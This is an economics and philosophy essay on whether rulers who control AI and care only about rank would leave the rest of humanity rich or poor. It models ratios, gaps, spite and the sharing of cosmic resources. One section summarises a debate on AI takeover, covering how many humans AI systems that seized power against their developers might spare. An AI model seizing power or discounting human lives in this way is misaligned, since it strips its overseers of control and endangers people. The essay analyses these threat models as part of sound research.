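# Whether Rulers Who Care Only About Rank Could Let Everyone Else Become Rich

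## What rank-based desires are and why the question arises

A rank-based desire concerns how one stands compared with others, not how much one has. An example is wanting the largest house in the street rather than just a warm one. Some economists have used such desires to explain why people in rich countries still feel short of things. In *Scarcity*, Claassen (2009) associates the idea with Thorstein Veblen, Fred Hirsch and Robert Frank. In their view, people pursue status through their careers and purchases, so wants keep rising along with production.

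These desires matter differently when the people who have them also rule. Suppose ten people control AI systems that can do almost any work a human can, including policing and soldiering. The systems do what the ten want, so the ten no longer need anyone else's labour or consent. Each of the ten already has more than a person can use and cares only about standing above everyone else. Space holds far more matter and energy than even ten billion people could consume. Can everyone else become rich in such a world, or does the ten's wish to stand above them require that they stay poor, shut out or powerless?

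The literature on advanced AI discusses this extreme case. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) considers the concentration of income and influence, which at its most extreme would mean that one nation, organisation or individual owns and controls everything. The paper claims that extreme concentration is more likely during a transition to machine superintelligence than in more familiar circumstances, but it does not claim that such concentration is likely.

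Bostrom and colleagues offer a reason for hope that rank-based desires put in doubt. In a sufficiently rich world, it may hardly matter how generous the powerful are, as long as their generosity is not zero. If a state could give everyone on Earth an excellent quality of life for 0.1% of its GDP, going from nothing to 0.1% would matter far more than going from 0.1% to 10%. They call this very small but non-zero willingness to spend on others "epsilon-magnanimity". The argument applies only to values that have a little support and no direct opposition, and that lose out only because resources are scarce. A ruler who merely prefers to spend on himself meets this condition, because he objects to other people's wealth only for what it costs him, and growth shrinks that cost. But growth does not weaken the objection of a ruler who dislikes other people being rich. Whether a rank-based desire amounts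 to that kind of objection depends on the form of the desire and on what the ruler wants to rank high in.

### Positional goods

Fred Hirsch coined the term "positional good" in his book *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). In an early part of the book, *The Neglected Realm of Social Scarcity*, he argued that no amount of growth can satisfy the desires for social distinction, exclusive access and positions of leadership. He distinguished the material economy, whose output can keep growing as productivity rises, from the positional economy, which covers anything that is "scarce in some absolute or socially imposed sense" or spoiled by crowding. Routledge's description of the book contrasts flushing toilets, which factories can make for everyone, with Rembrandts, whose supply is fixed.

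Hirsch never gave a short definition of positional goods, and later writers have defined them in different ways. Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, concludes from Hirsch's text that he meant scarce goods whose supply can't increase, or can barely increase, without a loss of quality, at least in the short or medium term. The limit on supply can be physical, as with old paintings and natural landscapes, or social. For example, a status symbol pleases its owner less as more people acquire one, and an "undiscovered" holiday spot stops being undiscovered when enough visitors find it, even if the beach is as beautiful as before.

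Robert Frank, whose usage prevails in economics, instead uses "positional goods" to mean goods whose value depends relatively heavily on how they compare with others of the same kind. The philosophers Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift mean goods whose value to the holder depends on the holder's place in the distribution. Tyssedal points out that these definitions pick out different things. Access to the seashore is fixed in supply, but people want it for the sea, not for any comparison. The comparative sense matters for rulers who care about rank, so here a positional good is one whose value to its holder depends on how much of it others have.

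Hirsch's point about supply still matters, because it separates two reasons why a good may be out of most people's reach. Some goods are positional by nature. *Positional Goods and Social Equality* (Cass 2023) calls them "position-defined" and gives the example of coming first in a race, which simply is finishing ahead of the others. Giving every runner a gold medal would not create more first places, and it would destroy what the runners wanted. No amount of economic growth can put such a good within most people's reach.

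A particular piece of land is out of reach for a different reason: there is only one of it. Growth may help here, since the shortage hurts only until someone can supply a good substitute. Whether rulers would mind such substitutes depends on why they want the land. A ruler who loves a beach for its sand and water has no reason to mind if other people acquire beaches just as good, but one who loves it because nobody else has one like it would lose what they value about it.

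People can also create scarcity deliberately. Hirsch's sons Donald and Philip returned to their father's idea 25 years later in *Note Biografiche*, where Donald observed that carbon emissions would become a positional good if everyone agreed to a strict and permanent limit on them. Rulers could similarly reserve a title, a place or a material for themselves and leave everything else unrestricted, which suggests that even a very rich society need not run out of ways to mark rank.

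### The forms the desire can take

"Standing above others" is ambiguous between at least four wishes, and they respond differently to growth.

Ordinal rank is a person's place in an order (first, second, third), regardless of the distances between places. A runner who cares only about winning the village race cares about ordinal rank. She is as satisfied to win by a second as by a minute, and she does not mind how fast the others run as long as she runs faster.

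A ratio is how many times as much one person has as another. A shop owner who thinks he should earn three times what his assistant earns cares about a ratio, so he is just as content if both incomes double.

A gap is what one person has minus what another has. A saleswoman who wants to take home £10,000 a year more than her colleague cares about a gap. If both get a rise of £50,000, she is still satisfied, although their pay is now closer in proportion.

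Lastly, a person may want other people to be badly off, regardless of how far he is above them. For example, a man may want the family next door to be unable to afford a car. Getting a better car himself would not satisfy this desire.

A small calculation shows how the four desires differ. Suppose a ruler has 100 units of wealth and a subject has 10, so the ratio is 10 and the gap is 90. If both amounts grow a thousandfold, the ruler has 100,000 and the subject 10,000. The ratio is still 10, but the gap widens to 90,000. If each instead receives 1,000 extra units, the ruler has 1,100 and the subject 1,010. The gap is still 90, but the ratio falls to about 1.09. In both cases the ruler is still first and the subject has made a large absolute gain, which is an improvement in what a person has, measured without reference to anyone else. A ruler who wants to be first, or who wants a gap of at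 least 90, can accept both outcomes. A ruler who wants to keep the ratio can accept only the thousandfold growth, and one who wants the subject to live on 10 units can accept neither.

### Threshold and maximising desires

Rank-based desires also differ in whether they can be satisfied. A threshold desire is satisfied once the person reaches a certain rank, ratio or gap, whereas someone with a maximising desire always wants a larger ratio or gap. The shop owner above has a threshold desire if earning three times his assistant's income is enough for him, and a maximising desire if he would then want four times.

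The wish to be first is a threshold desire, since no place lies above first. But a ruler who wants the largest possible ratio of his resources to his subjects' always has a reason to take more. Once he controls everything within reach except what his subjects have, he can raise the ratio only by taking from them, and each time he halves what they have, the ratio at least doubles, however little they had. Whether a ruler's desire has a threshold or is maximising probably matters more to the subjects than whether he counts in ranks, ratios or gaps, because even a very demanding threshold leaves room for them if the total is large enough.

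If each of the ten rulers wants to be first among all human beings, nine will be disappointed no matter how the subjects fare. In a passage that Cass quotes, Rawls makes the general point that "not everyone can have the highest rank" in a status system. The ten can all be satisfied only if each is content to belong to the top group, or if they rank themselves in different things.

It also matters whom the rulers compare themselves with, or what social scientists call their reference group. Rawls thought that people mostly compare themselves with others in the same or a similar group. If that held for the ten rulers, each would watch the other nine, and the wealth of ten billion strangers might not affect their rivalry at all. Cass doubts that separate comparison groups limit rivalry so much in societies as we know them, where people are likely to care a great deal about relative economic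 standing.

### What rulers can rank in, and what others might go without

People can hold rank in wealth, in exclusive possessions or in political authority, and each has a different price for everyone else.

A ruler who wants to rank first in wealth must have more than the subjects, but that alone doesn't determine how much the subjects have. They may have less than they otherwise could, and how much less depends on the form of the ruler's desire.

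An exclusive possession is one that others must do without, whatever else they own. In *Note Biografiche*, Philip Hirsch gives the example of very expensive golf club memberships in Southeast Asia, which he thought had little to do with enjoying golf and much to do with belonging to a globalised elite. Someone shut out of such a club may still be well off, and may even play on a better course. The loss becomes serious if the reserved good is something like medical treatment or a longer life, because no amount of other wealth makes up for it.

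Political authority most resembles the race. Commanding others requires that they not command in turn, so growth cannot give everyone more power. Cass likewise treats a person's standing as a citizen as a rank, assigned by institutions, and distinguishes it from esteem. Actors and athletes can enjoy far more admiration than other people while sharing the same basic rights with them. A ruler who wanted only to be the most admired person alive, and not to have authority over others, could therefore live among equal citizens.

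These kinds of rank can replace one another. Adam Smith believed that early commerce had led the rich to give up their power for "trinkets and baubles", which left them no more important than a prosperous tradesman. Cass, who cites the passage, adds an opposite example from Maoist China, where great wealth brought stigma and poverty could serve as evidence of commitment to the cause. Rulers who desire rank therefore may not desire it in money.

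### The size of the cosmic endowment

The hope that everyone could gain rests on how much there is to divide. The cosmic endowment is the matter and energy in space that a civilization starting from Earth could in principle reach. Bostrom and colleagues put it at 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ reachable stars, citing a 2013 paper by Armstrong and Sandberg. Even the lower figure would give each of ten billion people 100 million stars. The estimate assumes that self-replicating probes can cross the distances between galaxies at a meaningful fraction of the speed of light, and that the observable universe contains no other intelligent civilizations. On the same assumptions, and with advanced engineering, these resources could support about 10³⁵ biological human lives.

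*The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord 2021) gives a newer, larger estimate. The region that a spacefaring civilization could ever affect contains about 20 billion galaxies and at least 10²¹ stars, ten times the top of the earlier range. This is an outer bound, because it assumes leaving now and travelling at the speed of light, and real probes would be slower.

The figure would be lower if other civilizations were also expanding through space. *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations on prior estimates* (2021) models an expanding civilization that can gain "perhaps thousands of superclusters of galaxies", but stops where it meets another expanding civilization or where the accelerating expansion of the universe puts more distant galaxies out of reach.

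All of these numbers exceed anything that ten rulers could consume, so which one is right makes little difference to the question of rank. Timing may matter more, because most of the endowment would become usable only over very long periods, as Bostrom and colleagues note. Rulers who expected greatly extended lives might be willing to wait, but in the first decades rulers and subjects would have much less to divide than the figures for stars suggest.

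### Three positions

One view is that rank takes almost nothing from others, because rulers can keep their place, and even an enormous ratio between their wealth and everyone else's, while everyone else becomes far richer than anyone is today. A second view is that rank requires keeping others poor or excluded, because the rulers who matter want an ever larger distance, want exclusive goods, or act from spite, meaning they are willing to give something up so that others have less. The third view is that others can be rich but not powerful, because rulers guard their political authority most closely and can let their subjects have almost anything else.

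## The case that rank costs others almost nothing

When the holdings of the ruler and the subject in the earlier example grew a thousandfold, the ruler was still first and still ten times as rich. The same is true of any multiple. If a ruler holds *a*, a subject holds a smaller amount *b*, and growth multiplies both by *k*, then *ka* is larger than *kb*, and the ratio *ka*/*kb* is still *a*/*b*. So growth that multiplies everyone's holdings by the same number doesn't change ordinal rank or ratio, even if it makes the subject a million times richer.

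Under a fixed share, rulers and subjects each hold a constant fraction of all resources as the total grows, so both become richer while the ratio between them stays the same. A ruler who wants to be first, or to be a hundred times as rich as anyone else, gives up nothing by agreeing to this. A ruler who always wants a larger ratio might object, but he would have objected without the growth too.

But subjects benefit from this growth only if they own something when it begins, or if someone gives them a stake. A woman who starts with no land, shares or savings gains nothing even if growth multiplies holdings a millionfold, and she could not earn a stake through wages in a world where the rulers' machines do almost all the work.

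### The share a ruler needs

Suppose one ruler wants *R* times as much as each of *N* subjects, who all hold equal amounts. Call his share of the total *s*. The subjects divide the remaining 1 − *s*, so each has (1 − *s*)/*N*, and the ruler's share must be *R* times that:

*s* = *R*(1 − *s*)/*N*

Multiplying both sides by *N* gives *sN* = *R* − *Rs*. Collecting the terms in *s* then gives the share he needs:

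*s* = *R*/(*R* + *N*)

The table applies this to 8 billion subjects. The last column shows how many stars each subject would have if there were 10²⁰ to divide.

| Ruler's holdings as a multiple of each subject's (*R*) | Ruler's share of the total | Stars for each subject |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 2.5 parts in 10 billion | 12.5 billion |
| 1,000 | about 1.25 parts in 10 million | 12.5 billion |
| 1 billion | 11% | 11.1 billion |
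| 1 trillion | 99.2% | 99 million |

The ruler's share stays tiny until *R* gets close to the number of subjects. When the two are equal, he holds half of everything.

Elon Musk had about $432 billion at the end of 2024. The world's total wealth two years earlier was estimated at about $450 trillion. By these figures, he was nearly 8 million times as rich as the average person but held less than 0.1% of the total. A ruler could have a hundred times Musk's wealth advantage over the average person and still leave his subjects about 91% of all wealth.

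If ten rulers each want *R* times as much as each of *N* subjects, together they need 10*R*/(10*R* + *N*) of the total. With 8 billion subjects, that is only about one part in 800,000 if *R* is 1,000, but 56% if *R* is a billion.

Even at the trillionfold ratio, each subject has 99 million stars, though that is less than 1% of an equal share. How much worse off this makes them depends on what additional stars would be worth to people who already have so many.

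### Dividing the stars

The calculation can also start from the subjects' share. Suppose the rulers keep 99.99% of the cosmic endowment and the subjects get 0.01%. Bostrom and colleagues cite two star counts. On the higher one, 10²⁰, the subjects get 10¹⁶ stars, or 1.25 million for each of 8 billion people. On the lower one, 10¹⁸, each person gets 12,500, whereas everyone now alive shares one star. If a single ruler held the other 99.99%, he would have about 80 trillion times as much as any subject, which ought to satisfy all but the most demanding threshold desires.

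Scott Alexander made a more light-hearted argument of this kind in *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, published on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, in January 2026. The post addresses well-off people in Silicon Valley who worry that anyone who is not extremely rich before advanced AI arrives will belong to a permanent underclass. Alexander thinks a few oligarchs are unlikely to end up with everything. Even if they do, he argues, these well-off people will be fine. Their worst case is "owning a terraformed moon in one of [Dario Amodei's] galaxies", because Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has pledged to give 10% of his wealth to the less fortunate.

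By the figures above, a moon each is a low estimate. If a donor held 1% of 10²⁰ stars and gave away a tenth of them, each of 8 billion people would receive 12.5 million stars. But the estimate assumes that the donor has promised to give, and a ruler who had made no such promise could keep everything.

Alexander also makes fun of someone who spends the most important years in history getting rich and ends up with "a moon 20% bigger than the rest of us". He hopes to talk his readers out of caring about rank. A ruler who still cared about it could leave nearly everything to others, since holding 1.2 times as much as each of 8 billion people takes only 1.5 parts in 10 billion of the total.

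Lovre's essay *If the stars were given out today* imagines giving everyone in the world stars in proportion to their present wealth, which would keep all ranks and ratios the same as today. Lovre assumes there are 2 × 10²¹ stars, or about 4.4 million per dollar. People with less than $10,000, about two fifths of the population in the wealth report Lovre uses, would get on average about 3% as many stars as there are in the Milky Way. Those with more than $50 billion would each get about five million times as many stars as there are in the Milky Way.

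The result is much less generous if people settle only the Milky Way. A star then costs about $4,500, and people in the poorest group get an average of 0.16 of a star each. That is still a great deal of matter and energy for one person. But some people in that group own nothing or owe more than they own, and they get no stars if stars are divided in proportion to present wealth.

Multiplying everyone's wealth preserves their rank only as long as their shares last, and some people reject the idea that present holdings will turn into ownership of stars. *On owning galaxies*, a post on the forum LessWrong, attributes the idea to "a huge lack of imagination for the future". Alexander replied under the post that it is not obvious that something like property rights will survive, but that he would defend considering it as one of many possible scenarios.

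### Rulers who compare themselves only with their peers

The ruler in these calculations compares himself with every human being. If Rawls was right about reference groups, a real ruler is more likely to compare himself with a few people like him.

Robert Frank made this kind of comparison central to his economics, most fully in *Choosing the Right Pond* (1985). As the economist David Friedman explains in *Robert Frank, Status, and Income Redistribution*, Frank argued that people care about their relative status as well as their absolute income, and he showed how to include both in an otherwise conventional economic analysis. These comparisons are often local. In a 2004 lecture, *Does Rising Inequality Harm the Middle Class*, Frank described a nice suit as one that compares favourably with those of other people "in the same local environment". A lawyer's suit looks shabby if her colleagues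 wear better ones, but not if people in a distant city do.

Frank used the idea to explain pay within firms. Workers care how they rank among their colleagues, and nobody can be near the top unless others accept places near the bottom. According to *Status Over Money, Money Over Status*, which summarises the book, highly ranked workers accept less than they could earn elsewhere, in effect giving up money for status. Lower-ranked workers get extra pay to make up for their low rank. Pay therefore varies less between workers than the value of what they produce does.

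In Frank's firm, the people at the top pay those below them for their high rank. If rulers had to buy their rank this way, they would make their subjects richer. But low-ranked workers can demand this payment because they can leave for another firm. Subjects who have nowhere else to go, and whose labour the rulers don't need, have no such bargaining power.

Frank and Friedman also disagreed about whether the rich owe the poor anything for being lower in rank. In *Robert Frank's Reply to My Reply*, Frank writes that Friedman accepts one of his main claims, that the comparisons that really matter to people are with others like themselves. It follows that people who are not poor don't gain self-esteem from knowing that others are. Friedman used this to challenge Frank's case for redistribution, arguing that if the rich gain nothing from the low rank of the poor, it is hard to justify taxing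 them to compensate the poor for it.

Whoever was right about taxes, the claim they share is good news for the subjects of ten rulers, because the rulers would get no satisfaction from keeping their subjects poor.

The rulers might not keep ignoring their subjects. People decide who is like them partly by looking at what others have, so a subject who owns a million stars may look more like a peer than one who rents a flat does. Rivalry among the rulers could also affect the subjects, because a ruler who wants more stars than the other nine has a use for his subjects' stars, even if he never thinks about the subjects.

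### Why an indifferent ruler would share anything

A ruler who does not mind others being rich may still have no reason to make them rich. This is the main objection to the position. Suppose a ruler wants 1,000 times as much as each subject. He can satisfy that desire by keeping about one part in 8 million of everything and leaving the rest to the subjects, by taking everything, or by giving each subject a crust of bread and leaving most of the galaxies unused. These outcomes are equally good for his rank, so a minor consideration could settle the matter against the subjects, such as the bother of organising the transfers or a worry that people with resources might cause trouble.

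One reply is the faint generosity that Bostrom and colleagues call epsilon-magnanimity. If a minor consideration can sway an indifferent ruler, so can a little goodwill, and he needs less of it as growth continues.

To show how, they imagine an economy in which 5% of GDP would pay for a guaranteed income of $40,000 a year for everyone alive, plus futuristic healthcare and entertainment. By their calculation, world GDP would have to reach about $6 quadrillion, 50 to 75 times its 2017 level, depending on whether one adjusts for price differences between countries. That would take about six doublings. Over the past century, GDP per person doubled roughly every 35 years, and at that rate six doublings would take two centuries. But they cite the economist Robin Hanson, who argues that the economy could double every year or even every month once machines can do what human minds do.

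Each doubling of GDP halves the share of it that the same income costs. After six more doublings, with the same population, the $40,000 would cost less than 0.1% of GDP, the share that a very rich state spends on foreign aid in their other example.

Bostrom and colleagues also illustrate how a slight concern differs from none. A planner mostly wants people to have cheap meat but cares a little about animals. While the economy is small, she allows factory farming. As GDP rises, she eventually prefers to discourage it and let people pay more for meat. If she did not care about animals at all, she would never make this change.

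They suggest a few reasons why the powerful might care this much about others. A ruler who is unsure what morality requires may give some weight to the claim that other people's lives matter, and could act on it by giving up very little. He may also simply want "to not be a complete jerk". Not every ruler has to feel this way. Suppose each of the ten holds a tenth of 10²⁰ stars and only one is generous. If he gives away 0.1% of his stars, each of 8 billion people gets 1.25 million. His holdings relative to each of the other nine fall by 0.1%, which affects his rank only if the race among them is extremely close.

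This reply is stronger for a ruler with a threshold desire than for an ordinary selfish ruler. Someone who wants only to be 1,000 times as rich as each of his subjects needs less than 0.0001% of the total for that rank. If he also has all the comforts he wants, he has no competing use for the rest, and even faint goodwill might lead him to give nearly all of it away.

### Caring slightly and giving slightly

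The reply is weaker if the ruler has other uses for his stars, as a debate about AI systems shows. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt asks how many people would die if AI systems seized power against their developers' intentions. He argues that the AI systems could keep humans alive by slightly delaying their industrial expansion, probably by less than a month and very likely by less than a year. They would give up well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach, so a tiny amount of motivation might be enough.

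One commenter on the post called it a fallacy to assume that an agent who cares slightly about others will give them a small percentage of what it has. A billionth of everything might be a whole galaxy, and an agent with a use for galaxies would miss it. By the commenter's analogy, someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at $0.05 buys only peaches, unless he wants variety, rather than giving apples 1% of his pantry.

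The disagreement depends on whether a ruler gains less from each additional unit of resources he spends on himself. Suppose each unit that goes to others is worth 0.001 to him. If each unit he spends on himself is always worth 1, he gives nothing away, however much he has. Now suppose his gains diminish, so that *x* units spent on himself are worth √*x* to him. The next unit is then worth 1/(2√*x*), which falls to 0.001 when *x* reaches 250,000. He keeps 250,000 units and gives away everything beyond that. With a million units he gives away three quarters, and with a billion he gives away more than 99.9%. He cares as little about others as he did in the first case, but he gives because spending more on himself would be worth even less to him.

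Greenblatt replied that by slight caring he meant a willingness to give up perhaps a billionth or a trillionth of one's resources, whatever the total, and that he was not assuming diminishing returns. He thinks this is a natural way to care, since even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy. Another commenter answered that giving a fixed fraction regardless of the total looks like a human failure to respond to scale, which a superintelligent AI would be especially unlikely to share.

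That last objection is much weaker against human rulers, because it grants that humans may well behave this way. The research organisation Forethought makes a similar observation about charity in *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* (2026). When people learn that some charities do far more good per dollar than they had thought, they very rarely change how much of their money they give. They seem to give a fixed fraction of it to others. A ruler with this habit would give away more as his wealth grew, even if he always had other uses for the money.

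Eliezer Yudkowsky offers a human counterexample in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. The Earth intercepts about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's light. Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, has a fortune of $170 billion, and the same fraction of it is $77.18. Arnault would never notice losing that amount, but that isn't enough to make him send it to you.

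The example shows that a low cost is not a reason to give, but very rich people do give. Bostrom and colleagues report that the ten richest Americans gave at an average rate of about 10%, twice the rate in their basic-income example. Billionaires refuse most people who ask them for money and still give large sums to causes they choose. If such rulers chose their subjects as a cause, the subjects would do well, and giving everyone stars would at least not require choosing among 8 billion applicants.

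The first commenter under Greenblatt's post added that if weak motives can decide what happens, weak unkind motives can too. I find this point harder to answer for rulers than for machines.

A ruler's slight pleasure in other people's hardship could cancel out equally slight goodwill. Greenblatt agreed that such motives are possible but thinks AI systems are unlikely to actively want to kill people.

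### Several rulers with a weak shared concern

Having more than one ruler could help, because people who each care too little to pay for something alone may agree to pay for it together. Forethought calls such things moral public goods, which many people want for moral reasons, such as an end to poverty in distant countries. It credits the economist Milton Friedman with identifying the pattern. He wrote in 1962 that he benefited equally from the relief of poverty whether he or someone else paid for it, so people might contribute only if everyone else did.

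In Forethought's main example, a million people each own a galaxy. Each can fill it with simulations of himself, which nobody else values, or with something they all value, such as flourishing civilizations. Each values a galaxy of his own simulations a thousand times as much as a galaxy of the shared good. Acting alone, everyone chooses simulations. But if they all agree to switch, each gives up one galaxy of simulations and gets a million galaxies of the shared good, which are worth a thousand times as much to him.

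If *n* equally rich people make such an agreement, it benefits each of them only if he values his private use of resources less than *n* times as much as the shared good. Ten rulers would therefore each have to value the shared good more than a tenth as much as their private projects. Forethought tentatively suggests that people may value private goods thousands or millions of times as much as shared ones, in which case ten rulers would fund nothing. A single ruler has nobody to make an agreement with, and in this model he spends nothing on the shared good.

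These results assume that people never tire of their private projects. Forethought also considers people with threshold desires, who want a private good only up to a fixed amount. In that case one ruler may fund more of the shared good than many people would, because only his wants have to be met before anything is left over. So concentrated power is least harmful to the subjects when the rulers' desires have a limit.

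Rulers with rank-based desires would also sacrifice less in an agreement with one another than Forethought's example suggests. Suppose that the ten care only about their ranks and ratios relative to one another, apart from a faint concern for their subjects. If all ten give up half of their stars, their ranks and ratios stay the same, so even the faintest concern for their subjects makes the agreement worthwhile. The same holds if they give up 90%, even if each of them always wants a larger ratio.

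The difficulty is getting all ten to give up half of what they have. Each would do best by keeping everything while the other nine gave up half, since that would double his holdings relative to each of theirs. Governments usually solve this through taxes, but no government has authority over the ten. Forethought has found it surprisingly hard to design voluntary contracts that prevent this kind of cheating, even with very advanced technology. It also doubts that social pressure can work in groups larger than hundreds or thousands of people, but ten rulers who watch one another closely are well within that limit.

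An agreement would also serve any concerns the rulers shared. Forethought mentions that people might join forces to punish wrongdoers excessively. Ten rulers who all enjoyed seeing their subjects kept down could cooperate on that as easily as on making them rich.

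## The case that rank requires keeping others poor or excluded

A ruler who always wants a larger lead, rather than a lead of a certain size, will always care how rich his subjects are. Other rulers may not mind a rich population but insist on keeping one good, such as a much longer life, for themselves.

### Rulers who always want a larger lead

Suppose the total is fixed, as it would be once people had claimed every star within reach. Let *s* now stand for each subject's share of the total, rather than the ruler's. With *N* subjects, the ruler has 1 − *Ns*, and the ratio of his holdings to a subject's is

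(1 − *Ns*)/*s* = 1/*s* − *N*

This grows without limit as *s* falls towards zero. The gap between them is

(1 − *Ns*) − *s* = 1 − (*N* + 1)*s*

If a ruler's wealth is fixed, both the gap and the ratio between it and the subjects' wealth grow as the subjects get poorer. So a ruler who wants to maximise either one wants the subjects to have nothing.

A ruler who cares about the ratio has a stronger reason to take the last of his subjects' wealth than one who cares about the gap, though. In the earlier example where 8 billion subjects share 0.01% of everything, the ruler has about 80 trillion times as much as each of them. If he takes half of what they have, the ratio doubles to 160 trillion, but the gap grows by only about 0.005%. Taking the other half would widen the gap by another 0.005%, and then it could grow no further, whereas the ratio rises without limit as the subjects' share approaches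 zero.

This difference matters if rulers will give up a small fixed fraction of what they want, as people seem to do with charity. Suppose a gap-maximiser would accept a gap 0.1% smaller than the largest possible one. His subjects could then share about 0.1% of everything, or 12.5 million stars each if there are 10²⁰. But if a ratio-maximiser would otherwise leave each subject a loaf of bread, accepting a ratio 0.1% smaller would give each of them only an extra thousandth of a loaf.

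The two rulers also react differently to growth. If everyone's share stays fixed, growth widens the gap but leaves the ratio unchanged, so only a gap-maximiser gains from it. He would rather keep all the new wealth himself, but he would let his subjects have some if the growth depended on it. Suppose a ruler has 100 units and a subject has 10, and a joint project would bring the ruler 50 more and the subject 6 more. The gap would rise from 90 to 134, so a gap-maximiser would agree to the project. The ratio would fall from 10 to about 9.4, so a ratio-maximiser would refuse.

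If machines do almost all the work, however, few projects need the subjects' labour. A ruler who wants to be as far above them as possible would then welcome the growth but have no reason to share it.

So far, these rulers behave much like a ruler who cares nothing about rank and only wants as many stars as possible, since he would take everything too. The desire for rank makes a difference when making subjects poorer brings the ruler nothing, or when he has to give something up to do it, as the ratio-maximiser did by refusing the project.

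### Paying to make others poorer

A simple formula shows when spite is worthwhile to the person who feels it. Suppose the ruler has *x*, a subject has *y*, and the ruler's satisfaction is

*U* = *x* + *b*(*x* − *y*)

Here *b* is the weight he puts on the gap compared with his own wealth. If he pays 1 to destroy *k* of the subject's wealth, he loses 1 directly, and the gap grows by *k* − 1. He is better off if *b*(*k* − 1) is greater than 1, which means

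*k* > (1 + *b*)/*b*

If *b* is 0.25, he must destroy more than 5 for each unit he pays. Destroying exactly 5 widens the gap by 4, which is worth 1 to him and just covers the cost. If *b* is 0.01, he must destroy more than 101.

A ratio-maximiser is far more destructive, because he gains whenever his subject loses a larger proportion of wealth than he does. If the ruler has 100 and the subject has 10, a ruler who gives up 1 loses 1% of his wealth, so he gains if this destroys more than 0.1 of the subject's. A ruler a trillion times as rich as his subject would burn a star of his own to destroy slightly more than a trillionth of a star belonging to the subject.

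The formula with *b* reverses part of a well-known economic model of fairness. Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, wanted to explain why people in experiments often give up money to make outcomes more equal. For two people, their formula is

*U* = *x* − *α* max(*y* − *x*, 0) − *β* max(*x* − *y*, 0)

The number *α* measures how much a person minds being behind, and *β* measures how much he minds being ahead. For someone who is ahead, the formula reduces to *x* − *β*(*x* − *y*). Replacing *β* with −*b* gives the formula for the ruler, who enjoys being ahead.

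Fehr and Schmidt assume that *β* is never negative, which rules out people who like being ahead. They write that such people "clearly exist" but leave them out because including them would have virtually no effect on the results of the games in the paper. In one of these games, four players can contribute to a common pot and then pay to reduce one another's earnings. If reducing another player's earnings by 1 costs 0.20, a player who contributed nothing would pay to hurt a contributor only if his *b* were at least 0.75. If it costs 0.50, his *b* must be at least 3. Fehr and Schmidt consider values this high implausible.

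These numbers are higher than those from the two-person formula because the model averages the gap over all the other players. Hurting one of three other players changes that average by only a third as much as hurting a sole opponent would. Likewise, a ruler with 8 billion subjects would gain almost nothing from ruining one of them.

But a ruler can act on all his subjects at once. Suppose he can stop them from leaving Earth by giving up one star, and that each of them would otherwise have acquired 12,500 stars. Doing so is worthwhile for him if *b* is more than about 0.00008. So a ruler whose dislike of other people's wealth is too weak to detect in a four-person game could still choose to keep 8 billion people out of space.

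### What abundance does to spite

The diminishing value of extra wealth, which can make a rich ruler more generous, can also make spite cheaper for him.

In the formula above, another unit of wealth is always worth 1 to the ruler, apart from its effect on the gap. Suppose instead that having *x* units is worth 20√*x* to him. The next unit is then worth 10/√*x*, which is 1 when he has 100 units and 0.1 when he has 10,000. If *m* is the value of the next unit, paying 1 costs him *m* directly and *b* through the narrower gap. He is willing to pay if

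*k* > 1 + *m*/*b*

When *b* is 0.25, a ruler with 100 units of wealth gains only if he destroys more than 5 units of others' wealth for each unit he pays. That threshold falls to 1.4 when he has 10,000 units and 1.04 when he has a million. It never falls below 1, because each unit he pays also narrows the gap between him and them by 1.

A ruler who wants the subject to be poor, regardless of the gap between them, has no such limit. If *b* is the weight he puts on the subject's poverty, he only needs *k* to exceed *m*/*b*. With a million units, he would give up 25 to destroy slightly more than 1.

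Caring about the gap can also outweigh slight goodwill. The ruler in the earlier example valued a unit in other people's hands at only 0.001, yet he gave away most of his fortune. If he also cares about the gap between himself and a subject, he loses 2*b* on top of *m* by giving that subject a unit, because the gift narrows the gap by 2. When *b* is more than 0.0005, this total loss is always greater than 0.001, so he gives nothing, however rich he becomes.

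All of this assumes that the ruler will tire of gaining wealth but never of widening the gap between himself and everyone else. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) discusses a general version of this problem. As people become extremely rich, they can be expected to spend most of their resources on whichever desire is slowest to be satisfied. Optimists hope that this will be altruism, but the paper argues that selfish desires can be just as slow to satisfy. Someone might want to collect ever more galaxies, build more shrines to himself, or have more galactic-scale art installations than a "cosmic rival".

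Forethought also considers current giving by billionaires, who own about $16 trillion. At a 5% return, that wealth would bring in $800 billion a year, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or roughly 6% of that income. Forethought takes this as weak evidence that even vastly greater wealth would not much increase the fraction that people give. It still expects altruistic spending to take a larger share of resources in future, but doesn't think the argument shows that most resources will go to it.

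Rivalry between rulers could harm their subjects even if neither ruler wanted the subjects' stars. Forethought gives the example of Alice, who doesn't care about animals but could threaten to mistreat them to extort resources from Bob, who does care. A ruler who wanted to overtake a kinder rival could likewise threaten the rival's subjects, even if he bore them no ill will, because the rival cared about them.

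Whether abundance makes spite more or less likely depends on how quickly a larger gap loses value to the ruler compared with more wealth. The table gives the smallest amount that a ruler must destroy per unit he pays in three cases. In each, *b* is 0.25 and the subject owns so little that the gap is about equal to the ruler's wealth. The value of extra wealth falls as before. In the last column, the value of a larger gap falls faster, dropping to a tenth whenever the gap grows tenfold.

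| Ruler's wealth | Extra gap keeps its value | Extra gap loses value as fast as extra wealth | Extra gap loses value faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 1.4 | 5 | 41 |
| 1 million | 1.04 | 5 | 401 |

In the last column, the ruler always prefers a larger gap, but growth makes him less willing to give things up for it. So a desire to maximise the gap need not become more dangerous as a ruler gets richer.

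### Why someone at the top would begrudge others

The formulas don't explain why anyone would want to keep others down. Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, treats this desire as the reverse of envy. An envious person is hostile to other people's better fortune even when it takes nothing away from him, and would give something up to see them lose it. A better-off person can likewise want those below him to stay in their place, and begrudge them any advantage that would bring them level with him. If he also denies them benefits that he doesn't need and cannot use, Rawls calls this spite. Both grudging and spiteful people will give something up to preserve the gap between themselves and those below.

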